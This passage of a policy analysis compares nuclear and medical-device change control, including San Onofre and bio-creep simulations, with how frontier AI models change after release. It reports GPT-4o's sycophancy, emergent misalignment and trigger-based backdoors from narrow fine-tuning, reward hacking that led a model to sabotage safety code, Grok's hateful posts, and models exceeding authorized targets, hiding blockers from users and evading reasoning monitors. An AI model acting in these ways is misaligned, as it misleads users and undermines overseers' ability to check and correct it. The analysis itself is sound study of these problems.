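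These guides are more permissive for components than for accidents. Doubling one valve's failure rate may hardly affect the plant if there is a second valve, but doubling the accident rate would double how often the plant had to rely on its defenses. The dose guide also becomes stricter as a plant approaches its limit.

A licensee that stays within the numerical limits still has to meet the NRC's other requirements, including its design standards. The guide also limits the criterion on new accidents to those about as likely as the accidents already in the safety analysis report, because almost any change could cause some far-fetched accident.

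### San Onofre

The best-known dispute over a 50.59 evaluation concerns San Onofre, a California plant where Southern California Edison operated two reactors. Each reactor had two steam generators, in which hot, radioactive water from the reactor flowed through thousands of thin tubes and boiled clean water outside them. The tube walls kept the radioactive water out of the rest of the plant.

The original tubes were wearing out, so Edison ordered four new steam generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and installed them between 2009 and 2011. Each new unit had 9,727 tubes, compared with 9,350 in the old design. The tubes were made of a different alloy, and Mitsubishi had removed a central support column and redesigned the supports meant to limit vibration. Edison obtained license amendments for related changes to the technical specifications, but concluded under 50.59 that the rest of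 the replacement did not need one.

On 31 January 2012, operators shut down Unit 3 after a tube in one of its new steam generators began to leak. The generators had run for less than a year. Any release of radioactivity was too small to endanger the public. Unit 2 was already shut for refueling, and inspections of the two reactors found wear on more than 3,000 tubes. Eight tubes from Unit 3 later failed pressure tests.

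Investigators found that fast-moving steam and water had made some tubes vibrate and rub against their neighbors. Mitsubishi's computer model had greatly underestimated the speed of the flow, and the supports did not hold the tubes firmly enough to prevent the movement.

Edison proposed to restart Unit 2 at 70% power. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that this required a license amendment and therefore an opportunity for a public hearing. An NRC licensing board agreed in May 2013 that the NRC's review of the restart was in effect an amendment proceeding. On 7 June, Edison announced that it would close both reactors permanently, citing uncertainty about when or whether Unit 2 could restart. The Commission later vacated the board's decision because the closure had left nothing to decide.

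In July 2012, the NRC's special inspection team compared the major design changes with the safety analysis report's description of the original steam generators and found that Edison had reviewed them appropriately under 50.59. The team left open whether Edison's use of different computer programs for its stress analysis departed from approved methods of evaluation. In December 2013, the NRC also cited Edison for failing to verify the design of the new generators adequately, but that finding concerned the engineering and did not settle whether Edison should have sought an amendment.

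The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency independently, was more critical of the NRC. The Inspector General's October 2014 report found that the inspectors who reviewed Edison's 50.59 package in 2009, before the leak, had missed an opportunity to identify weaknesses in it. Because they had not questioned those weaknesses, the NRC could not be sure that Edison had been right to proceed without an amendment.

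### What San Onofre says about self-judgment

A 50.59 evaluation can be no better than the engineering behind it. The safety analysis report already covered a ruptured steam generator tube, so a key question was whether the new design made a rupture more likely. Mitsubishi's model did not show that it did, so an honest evaluator who trusted the model could have answered no to every question and been wrong.

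The rule may also have influenced the design. According to Mitsubishi's root cause report, its engineers considered changes that would have reduced the proportion of steam around the tubes. One reason for rejecting them was that they might have made the new generators harder to justify under 50.59. Mitsubishi gave other reasons too, so the rule was not necessarily decisive. Still, a company that wants to avoid a slow approval has a reason to prefer a design that looks like the old one, even when a larger change would be safer.

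The case is weaker evidence that prior approval would have prevented the leak. NRC reviewers would have started with the same mistaken calculations. They, or outside experts at a hearing, might have questioned the flow speeds, but nobody can know whether they would have found the error. The leak monitors and the plant's leakage limits worked regardless of who had judged the change, and operators shut the reactor down before a tube burst.

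One failure also cannot show how often licensees misjudge their changes. Measuring that would require checking many evaluations, including those for changes that caused no trouble.

### Part 53 for new reactors

The NRC has since written a different test for newer designs in a final rule known as Part 53. The rule appeared on 30 March 2026 and was due to take effect on 29 April, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Part 53 is an optional route to a license, and plants licensed under Part 50 continue to use section 50.59.

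Part 53 relies more on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often different chains of failures would occur and how much harm they would do. Section 53.1550, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Licensing-basis information*, still lets a licensee make a change without an amendment if the technical specifications stay the same and the change meets every condition on a new list.

| Subject | Section 50.59 | Section 53.1550 |
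|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of accidents | No more than a minimal increase | No chain of failures becomes newly risk significant or exceeds its limit, and total risk stays within the plant's objective |
| Consequences | No more than a minimal increase | The same for design-basis accidents, and the risk limits above also apply |
| New accidents | No accident of a different type | No new design-basis accident |
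| Equipment and defenses | Limits on malfunctions and on changes to barriers | No downgrading of safety-related equipment, and no more than a minimal loss of defense in depth (overlapping layers of protection) |
| Methods of evaluation | Results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has approved the method for that use | As in 50.59, or an industry standard endorsed by the NRC allows the method |

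The largest difference is that, for accident frequency, a licensee under section 50.59 compares the changed plant with the plant as it was, while a licensee under Part 53 mostly compares it with fixed limits. Suppose a change made an accident 50% more frequent, from once in 10,000 years to about once in 6,700. Under NEI 96-07 this would be more than a minimal increase. Under Part 53 the licensee might be able to proceed if the risk stayed within the limits and the change met the other conditions.

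Fixed limits give a licensee with a very safe plant more room to change it. They also make the decision depend heavily on the risk model, which may omit failures its developers did not imagine. Part 53 keeps the conditions on defense in depth and new design-basis accidents partly to guard against such omissions. It also requires licensees to report the cumulative effect of their changes on safety margins at least every 24 months.

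### The 2026 proposal to change 50.59

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The NRC's proposal of 1 July 2026 would loosen section 50.59 in two ways. It was still a proposal in early December 2026, so the eight criteria remained in force unchanged. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reported that NRC Chairman Ho Nieh expected the overhaul to run "well into next year".

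The NRC did complete other rules in the autumn, but they concern different subjects:

- Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes a final rule on using test data from government demonstration reactors in license applications.
- Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) covers hearings. The NRC aims to finish most within about a year, although they often took several years before.
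- Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) covers a direct final rule that focuses the NRC's independent safety committee on novel and safety-significant issues.

Faster hearings could still affect how licensees use 50.59. If an amendment takes less time, a licensee has less reason to design a change to avoid one.

The proposal's first change to 50.59 would let a licensee use a risk model to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunctions is minimal, based on how the licensee's proposed change affects the expected frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. The NRC must already have accepted the model in an earlier application, and the model must fully cover the proposed change. The licensee would also have to maintain safety margins and defense in depth. The licensee could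 still use engineering judgment instead of a risk model, and the other six criteria would continue to apply.

The second change concerns methods of evaluation. The NRC argues that some licensees now need an amendment to replace an old calculation with a more accurate one, which discourages them from improving their analysis. Under the proposal, the NRC could approve a licensee's program for checking its computer models. The program would test whether the software solves its equations correctly, whether the results match reality and how uncertain they are. The licensee could then adopt a new method without NRC approval if the method passed these tests.

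This resembles a PCCP more than the rest of 50.59 does, because the NRC would agree to the tests before the new method existed. The NRC cites FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of computer models as the most prominent example of a regulator moving from reviewing each model to reviewing the process for checking models. The NRC would require a separate program for each method of evaluation, because one general process could not suit every reactor and every kind of calculation. It expects the approach to be especially useful for new reactor designs, which have little operating data when they are licensed and whose methods could improve as more data becomes available.

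The San Onofre case suggests that much would depend on those programs. A good comparison with real measurements might expose a model that underestimates flow speeds. But if the comparison covered the wrong conditions, a licensee could adopt a faulty model with no further NRC review.

Some in Congress have questioned whether the NRC adequately evaluated the combined effect on safety of its overhaul, in which they counted 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. In their letter to Nieh of 18 September 2026, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they also asked the NRC to justify each material change to a requirement and each elimination of one.

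## Can many small permitted changes add up to a large one?

Under a PCCP, a comparability protocol or a 50.59 evaluation, changes are mainly judged one at a time. A company can therefore meet the test for every change and still end up with a product that the regulator would have refused at the start.

### Which version should an update match?

Suppose a patient monitor detects 92% of dangerous events, and each update is allowed to be up to 2 percentage points worse than the version before it. The first update could detect 90%, the second 88% and the tenth only 72%, all without breaking the rule. If the maker instead has to compare each update with the original device, the detection rate can't fall below 90%, however many updates the maker releases.

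FDA's patient monitor example compares sensitivity with that of the original device, so the permitted losses do not accumulate. Section 515C(c) requires competitors to compare their 510(k) devices with the version FDA authorized, so a slow decline under one maker's plan does not lower the standard for the next. But if the first device has improved under its plan, the newcomer only has to match the older, weaker version.

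More test data does not solve the problem of comparing each update only with the version before it. A larger test measures the difference between the two more precisely, which makes it easier to show that an update is within the margin. With enough data, a model that is truly 1.9 points worse than its predecessor will pass almost every time.

### Passing by luck

Even with a fixed comparison version, a maker that tests many updates has many chances to get a wrong result. Suppose an unacceptable update passes its test 5% of the time by luck. If a maker tests 20 such updates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With the stricter confidence interval in the patient monitor example, a model exactly at the limit passes about 2.5% of the time, which still gives a chance of about 40% that at least one of 20 such updates passes.

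Few makers would propose 20 bad updates in a row. If only four of the 20 were unacceptable, the chance that at least one of them would wrongly pass would be about 19% at the 5% rate.

The harm from passing an update that should have failed also depends on which version the maker uses for comparison. If the maker compares each update with the previous version, the bad version becomes the standard for the next test, and any further decline starts from there. If the maker compares each update with the original, the next update has to meet the original standard, so the mistake usually lasts only until that update.

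### The bio-creep study

Drug researchers use "bio-creep" to mean a gradual decline in drugs' effectiveness across a series of trials, which can happen when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the one before. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examined whether AI devices could decline in the same way under the change plans FDA had proposed that year. FDA's discussion paper had not specified how to decide which updates to approve under a plan.

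The study simulated six approval policies for a device that sorts patients into two groups, and ran each simulation 50 times. Under four of the policies, each new model must pass a test against a comparison version. It must improve on that version in sensitivity, specificity or both, and must not lose more than 5 points of either.

In the first simulation, each proposed model is 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that gets worse alternates. Each update looks like a reasonable trade, but after two in a row both measures are 1.25 points worse. In the second simulation, the proposed models improve for 15 rounds, then alternate between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

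| Policy | What a new model must match | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing, since the policy allows no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing, since the policy approves every update | Not reported | 71.1% |
| Reset | The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every approved version, with a limit on bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
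| BABR | The same, with extra allowance for proven gains | 77.7% | 79.9% |

When the models steadily got worse, comparing each with the last approved version let sensitivity fall by more than 7 points over 200 rounds, and specificity by almost as much. Comparing each with the first version largely prevented this. But the same policy did badly in the second simulation, where it approved about 42 updates. Many of them reversed earlier gains, because a model could be much worse than its predecessor and still outperform the weak original.

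BAC and BABR did well in both. Under these policies, a new model has to pass a comparison with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest. BAC, short for "bad approval count", also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this allowance, and the developer gets that part back when the test drops out of the window.

BABR adds to the allowance when a model proves better than the last benchmark, a version that had itself shown a clear improvement. Feng and colleagues did not base this reward on the number of approvals because a developer could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two models that each pass against the other.

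The price of this caution is that good updates arrive later. In another simulation, each proposed model was 4 points better than the last approved one. The five policies that allow updates all ended with a sensitivity of about 80%. Averaged over the 20 rounds, however, sensitivity was 75.3% under BAC, 77.1% under Reset and 79.0% under Blind. (The text of the paper mentions a 4% gap between the final models under BABR and Reset, but its table of results shows none.)

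BAC failed when changing conditions altered which model was better. The proposed models were worse on average than the approved one but looked better at certain times. The device ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a device that was never updated. BAC relies on a model's past results to predict its future ones, and in this case the past results were not predictive. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this weakness by studying approval policies for data whose distribution shifts. It notes that the earlier error controls hold only if the distribution stays the same.

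These simulations show that a policy can fail, but not how often real makers would cause such a decline, and the first was set up to produce it. Still, a maker could propose worse models without meaning any harm. Feng and colleagues give the examples of a maker that wants a cheaper model with fewer inputs and one that repeatedly overfits its training data.

### Ten small increases at a nuclear plant

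The NRC explained in 1999 that, under Section 50.59, a licensee must judge a change against the plant as it now exists, including any changes made since it was licensed. Each permitted increase in risk therefore becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

For radiation doses, the permitted increase shrinks as the dose approaches the regulatory limit, because the 10% guide in NEI 96-07 applies to the remaining gap. The guide was already in the draft that Pietrangelo (1999) sent the NRC for the Nuclear Energy Institute, and the institute's *NEI 96-07, Appendix C* (2011) still applied it.

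Each change may use up at most a tenth of the remaining gap between the dose and the limit, so the dose never reaches the limit. Ten changes of the full 10% leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original gap. With a starting dose of 15 rem and a limit of 25 rem, they could raise the dose to about 21.5 rem. The first change may add 1 rem, and the tenth only about 0.4.

The NRC's review guideline for a particular accident can end the series of changes sooner. In one NRC example, a fuel-handling accident would give a thyroid dose of 25 rem, where the limit is 300 rem and the guideline is 75 rem. The first change may add 27.5 rem. The 10% rule alone would let a second change raise the dose to 77.25 rem, but the licensee has to stop at 75 rem.

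The guides for likelihood do not shrink in this way. Ten increases of just under 10% would make an accident almost 2.6 times as frequent, turning one expected every 1,000 years into one expected about every 390. Five doublings would make a valve 32 times as likely to fail. Other requirements would stop the series at some point. For example, equipment must still meet its design requirements, and an accident may not move into a more frequent category, although the categories are broad.

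In 1999, the NRC was concerned that many small changes could add up to a large one. It had proposed that licensees describe how each change affected the probability or consequences of accidents, so that its staff could follow the cumulative effect. Many commenters called the proposal burdensome and unnecessary. One objection was that licensees would have to quantify increases they had assessed only by engineering judgment.

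The NRC's staff had already run into the same difficulty. Travers (1999), in *Plans for Final Rule*, told the commissioners that the staff could not find a meaningful figure for a minimal increase in probability that would apply to all accidents and malfunctions. Without such figures, nobody can add up the increases.

The NRC dropped the reporting duty and relied on the criteria themselves and on the existing requirement to keep the safety analysis report up to date. An updated report gives the next evaluator an accurate starting point, but it does not show how much the plant has changed since the NRC licensed it. Twenty-seven years later, Part 53 introduced a duty to report cumulative effects, but only for reactors licensed under that rule.

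A moving comparison does have the advantage of protecting improvements, though this worried some commenters. Suppose an upgrade cuts the dose in the fuel-handling accident from 50 rem to 25. A later change that raised it to 65 rem would need approval, although an increase from 50 to 65 would have counted as minimal. A licensee that improves its plant therefore loses some freedom to make it worse again.

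### What the remedies cost

A fixed comparison version is the easiest remedy for software, since the maker can keep the original. But it doesn't protect later gains. Comparing each update with both the original and the most recent version, as FDA advises, prevents a sudden drop but not a slow one. If the monitor had improved from 92% to 97%, and both comparisons allowed a drop of up to 2 points, later updates could take it to 95%, 93%, 91% and then 90%.

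Comparing each update with the best version so far would keep the monitor at 95% or above. But the highest score out of many is probably partly luck, so the maker might have to reject good updates that fail to match it. BABR reduces this problem by requiring proof of improvement before a version becomes a benchmark.

A plan could also limit the total loss across all updates, for example to 3 points of sensitivity. The maker could then accept losses where they bring the most benefit, perhaps in exchange for a large fall in false alarms. But someone has to keep a running total, which would include the measurement error from every update. Once the total reached the limit, even an urgent repair would need the regulator's approval if it reduced sensitivity at all.

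Limiting the total chance of a wrong pass takes more test data. To keep that total at 2.5% over 20 updates, the maker of the patient monitor could allow only a 0.125% chance for each update. It would then need about 1,220 events per update, instead of about 640, to give a good model the same 80% chance of passing.

If the maker also used fresh test data each time, 20 updates would take about 24,400 events. Someone has to establish the patient's true condition for each event, and for some devices it becomes known too late. Feng and colleagues discuss a blood test for cancer whose developer, GRAIL, was checking its results against diagnoses made within 30 months. If GRAIL updated such a test every month, it could release 30 versions before it had complete results for the first. The test results would probably also affect what doctors and patients did next, which can make the test's true accuracy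 impossible to measure.

Periodic full reviews can catch what the automatic tests miss. Feng and colleagues found that their policies could not limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggested that experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. This takes expert time, and a maker that updates monthly would release about 24 versions between reviews. The reviewers must also choose the version against which later updates will be compared. If they accept a slightly worse device at each review, the device will keep getting worse, but more slowly.

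Reviewers eventually have to replace the comparison version, because it goes out of date as use and threats change. Suppose an AI model's filter blocked 95% of known attacks when a regulator authorized it, but blocks few of the attacks people use two years later. A new filter that is equally weak against those attacks would pass, since it is no worse than the original. The developer would need to add the new attacks to the test and meet an absolute standard on them.

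Non-inferiority tests also limit only declines in performance. A model that gets better at breaking into computer systems will pass any test that requires it to do this at least as well as the original. For abilities that could cause harm, a plan therefore needs a ceiling on test scores, above which the developer must go back to the regulator. The ceiling must stay the same across updates, because one set 2 points above the previous version's score could rise by 20 points in ten updates.

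## How do frontier models change after release, and how much does it matter?

A plan approved in advance works only if its author can foresee roughly what each change will do and choose tests that would reveal any harm. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies made several changes whose effects surprised them, including a few that had looked minor.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers keep fine-tuning models after release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one model and evaluates the result.

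Part of this training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. Some signals reward correctness or safety, others reward answers that users like, and the balance between them shapes how the model behaves.

OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. It also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's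 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before launch.

| Check | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | These mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none measured sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | The users seemed to like the new version |
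| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some thought the model's behavior felt slightly off |

The company relied on good numbers despite the unease of a few experts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI had relied partly on user ratings both to train the model and to judge it. The trial therefore could not show that users were rewarding the wrong thing. A change control plan with the same tests as its acceptance criteria would have allowed the update. FDA's advice to consider the combined effect of changes would have helped only a little, because OpenAI tested the combined model but had no test for the problem.

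OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The company could act this fast because it ran the model on its own servers and had kept the old version, but the rollback could not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

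OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. Afterwards, it said one lesson was that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It said it would add sycophancy tests and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely.

OpenAI now publishes safety documents for some updates as well as for new models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, covers subjects including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), mental health, false statements and deception. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October and covering GPT-6.1 Terra, has many of the same headings. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists an addendum for a further update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October, 22 days after the 7 October document. Repeating the same tests makes it easier to compare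 versions, which any change plan would need.

### Fine-tuning by customers

Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model. The customer uploads examples of the answers it wants, and the developer trains a private copy on them. The customer usually has one job in mind and tests the copy on that job.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. They then asked the new model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. On a wider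 set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

Two comparison models did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers trained one on secure code and the other on the same kind of insecure code, but with examples in which the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The harm therefore seems to have come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, and a reviewer who looked only at the code could not have told the harmful data from the harmless.

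The team also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Without the trigger it looked almost normal, so standard tests would have missed the problem.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on narrow sets of bad advice, on subjects such as medicine and finance, also produces emergent misalignment. Some of the trained models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) traced much of the effect to a few patterns of activity inside the model, one of which resembled a "toxic persona". Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behavior.

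Developers can cause the same problem in their own training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato et al., 2025) describes a model at Anthropic that learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. As it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in other ways. When the team asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. As with the security class, presenting the act as permitted changed its effect. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable cut the wider misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated.

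These researchers chose data likely to produce the effect, so their rates do not show how often it would occur with ordinary customers. But their results are a reason not to let customers fine-tune freely under a change plan just because the model still does well at their task. Someone would also have to rerun the broad tests of behavior on each customer's copy.

### The Grok incident of July 2025

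A system prompt is easier to read than a model's weights, but the experience of xAI, which makes the Grok models, suggests that the prompt's effects are no easier to foresee. Grok replies publicly when people tag it in a post on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler.

A few days later, xAI said publicly that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it had updated code that fed into the bot, but not the underlying language model. It said the update unintentionally brought back old instructions, which stayed active for about 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot's replies.

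xAI experimented with the instructions to find the cause and singled out three passages. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these passages led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread.

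A reviewer might have objected to the first of these lines, but the other two read like ordinary style advice. An instruction to match a post's tone is harmless when the post is about gardening but dangerous when it is abusive, so its effect depends on inputs that the prompt's author does not choose. A developer can still test for this, for example by running each new prompt on a fixed set of hostile threads. xAI could have done this before the incident, as it ran similar experiments afterward.

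A rule that required tests whenever staff edited the system prompt might have missed this change, because xAI had set out to update other code. The rule would need to cover all the instructions that reach the model, however they get there.

xAI had already had trouble with Grok's prompt. In May 2025 it blamed an unauthorized edit for replies that brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, and it began to publish its prompts. Publication let outsiders read the instructions but did not prevent the July incident. xAI's account is also the only detailed one, and it gave no figure for how many of Grok's replies were affected.

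### Gains from scaffolding and computing effort

Developers and their customers can also make a model more capable without any training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas, 2023) surveys ways to do this, such as better prompts, tools, agent loops and choosing the best of several answers, along with cheap fine-tuning. It estimates each method's "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. Most of the methods were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the benchmarks concerned, and some more than twentyfold. Their one-time cost was usually below 1% of the original training cost.

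Those figures come from older and weaker models, but later results show similar effects. In *The "think" tool* (2025), Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a tool that only let it write down a thought between steps. The test simulated customer service with detailed company policies. On airline tasks, the tool and a prompt with examples of how to use it raised the success rate from 37% to 57%. The tool alone helped much less. On retail tasks, where the policies were simpler, the tool raised the rate only from 78.3% to 81.2%. The model's weights did not change, and an engineer could have added the tool in a few lines of code.

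The amount of computation a model uses on a task can matter as much. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested models on simulated attacks against computer networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and it required more money but no extra skill from the person running the attack. Performance rose by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in the limit, with no sign of leveling off.

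A developer that tests a model at the lower budget could therefore underestimate what a customer can do with it at the higher one. Because the trend is smooth, the developer can test at a few budgets and extrapolate, with some risk. But Kapoor, Stroebl, Kirgis and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in most of their comparisons.

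Companies also change the model and its scaffolding together, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it updated the scaffolding of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the two changes together made the agent 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol on Mind2Web, a test of using websites. A customer who adopts only the new model can't tell from this figure how much of the speedup to expect.

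### One release measured many ways

A version update can change many behaviors at once, improving some and worsening others. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Across 54,000 Codex tasks, OpenAI also counted about half as many of the more serious signs of misalignment in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it found the new model harder to monitor.

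GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception".

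The table adds OpenAI's benchmark results and safety findings from the system card. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports the benchmark results, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes and discusses the system card.

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Multistep professional work (Agents' Last Exam) | 5.2 points higher, at less than a third of the cost |
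| Scientific work (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 9 points higher, at less than a third of the cost |
| Improper actions in simulated workplace tasks | Fewer |
| Most alignment tests | About the same |
| Mentioning known obstacles | Worse in two tests |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse at first, and OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses |
| Monitoring of its written reasoning | The model evaded monitors better in some tests |
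| Signs of recognizing a test | More, which makes the other safety results harder to trust |

The omissions matter because people use these models for long tasks they do not watch. Suppose someone asks an agent to reconcile a year of invoices and the file for March is missing. Stopping to report this would delay the work, but if the agent finishes the other eleven months without mentioning the missing file, the user may file wrong accounts.

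It is hard to say how much worse the omissions became. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report by The New Stack that the model was "twice as likely" to hide coding failures, but notes that the headline omitted what the model was being compared with. A doubling from 1% to 2% would also call for a different response than a doubling from 20% to 40%.

A regulator would need to decide beforehand how to treat such a mixed result. If the plan required the new version to match the old one on every measure, the omissions could have stopped the release, and users would have waited for a cheaper and more capable model. If the plan used an average over all the measures, the new version would probably have passed with its decline hidden. The first rule seems better for behavior that users can't easily check. But a long list of criteria makes a good update more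 likely to fail one by chance, as with FDA's ten benchmarks.

OpenAI found that adding a few sentences of instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions, which a new training run had made worse. A business that calls the same model from its own agent does not get those instructions unless it writes similar ones. Test results for GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex would therefore not be enough to approve it everywhere else.

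Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described early users' feedback as mostly negative and wrote that the model solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what its user wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". People who post their reactions are not a representative sample, but the complaints suggest that higher benchmark scores did not make the model better for everyone.

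### Released weights

In all these cases, the company could still change or switch off its model. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses that control, because anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it. The developer can publish a better version, but it can't make people install it or recall the old one. Filters on its own servers don't protect copies running elsewhere.

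Others may change the model in ways its developer did not choose. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. The next month the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version retrained to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Many people would call this an improvement, but access to a model's weights also lets someone remove its refusals to help with serious crimes.

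A developer can't correct model weights after releasing them, so it has to consider beforehand how other people might change them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as someone determined to misuse it might. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's threshold for "High" risk in those fields. This result helped persuade OpenAI to release the weights.

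Such a test gives better evidence than testing only the model as released, but it can go out of date even if the weights stay the same. The team could use only the training methods, tools and budgets of 2025. A user in 2028 may have better scaffolding and cheaper computing, and the developer will have no way to respond. The decision to publish weights therefore does not belong among the routine changes in a plan. After publication, the developer could not enforce the plan's later tests or rollback procedures on the copies.

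### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

Sorting these changes by size and reviewing only the large ones would be convenient. A regulator could measure changes to the weights by training compute, as some legal thresholds for modified models do, and changes to prompts and scaffolding by lines of text or code.

The cases above show how badly this would work. Betley and colleagues also found a weaker form of their effect in an open model from the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which Alibaba had trained on more than 5.5 trillion tokens of code and related text. If their 6,000 examples averaged 500 tokens each, the extra training used 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of that. The passages that xAI blamed for Grok's behavior would fit on a postcard. By contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra was an entirely new release, but most of its alignment scores hardly changed.

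One reason is that a large model has already learned many ways of behaving from its training text, including bad ones, so a small change only has to make one of these behaviors more likely. The OpenAI study of persona features supports this explanation, since a few internal patterns accounted for much of the change and a little more training reversed it.

A small gain in reliability at each step can also become a large gain on long tasks. Suppose an agent must complete 50 steps, and any error ruins the task. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it finishes about 8% of its tasks (0.95⁵⁰). At 98% per step, it finishes about 36%. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so the difference would usually be smaller. But a tool that catches a few errors can still make an unusable agent useful, and that could include an agent someone wants to use for an attack.

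The number of users also matters, because an error too rare to show up in testing can still reach many people. If an update caused one seriously harmful answer in every 10,000 conversations, and 500 million people each had one conversation a week, they would receive 50,000 such answers every week.

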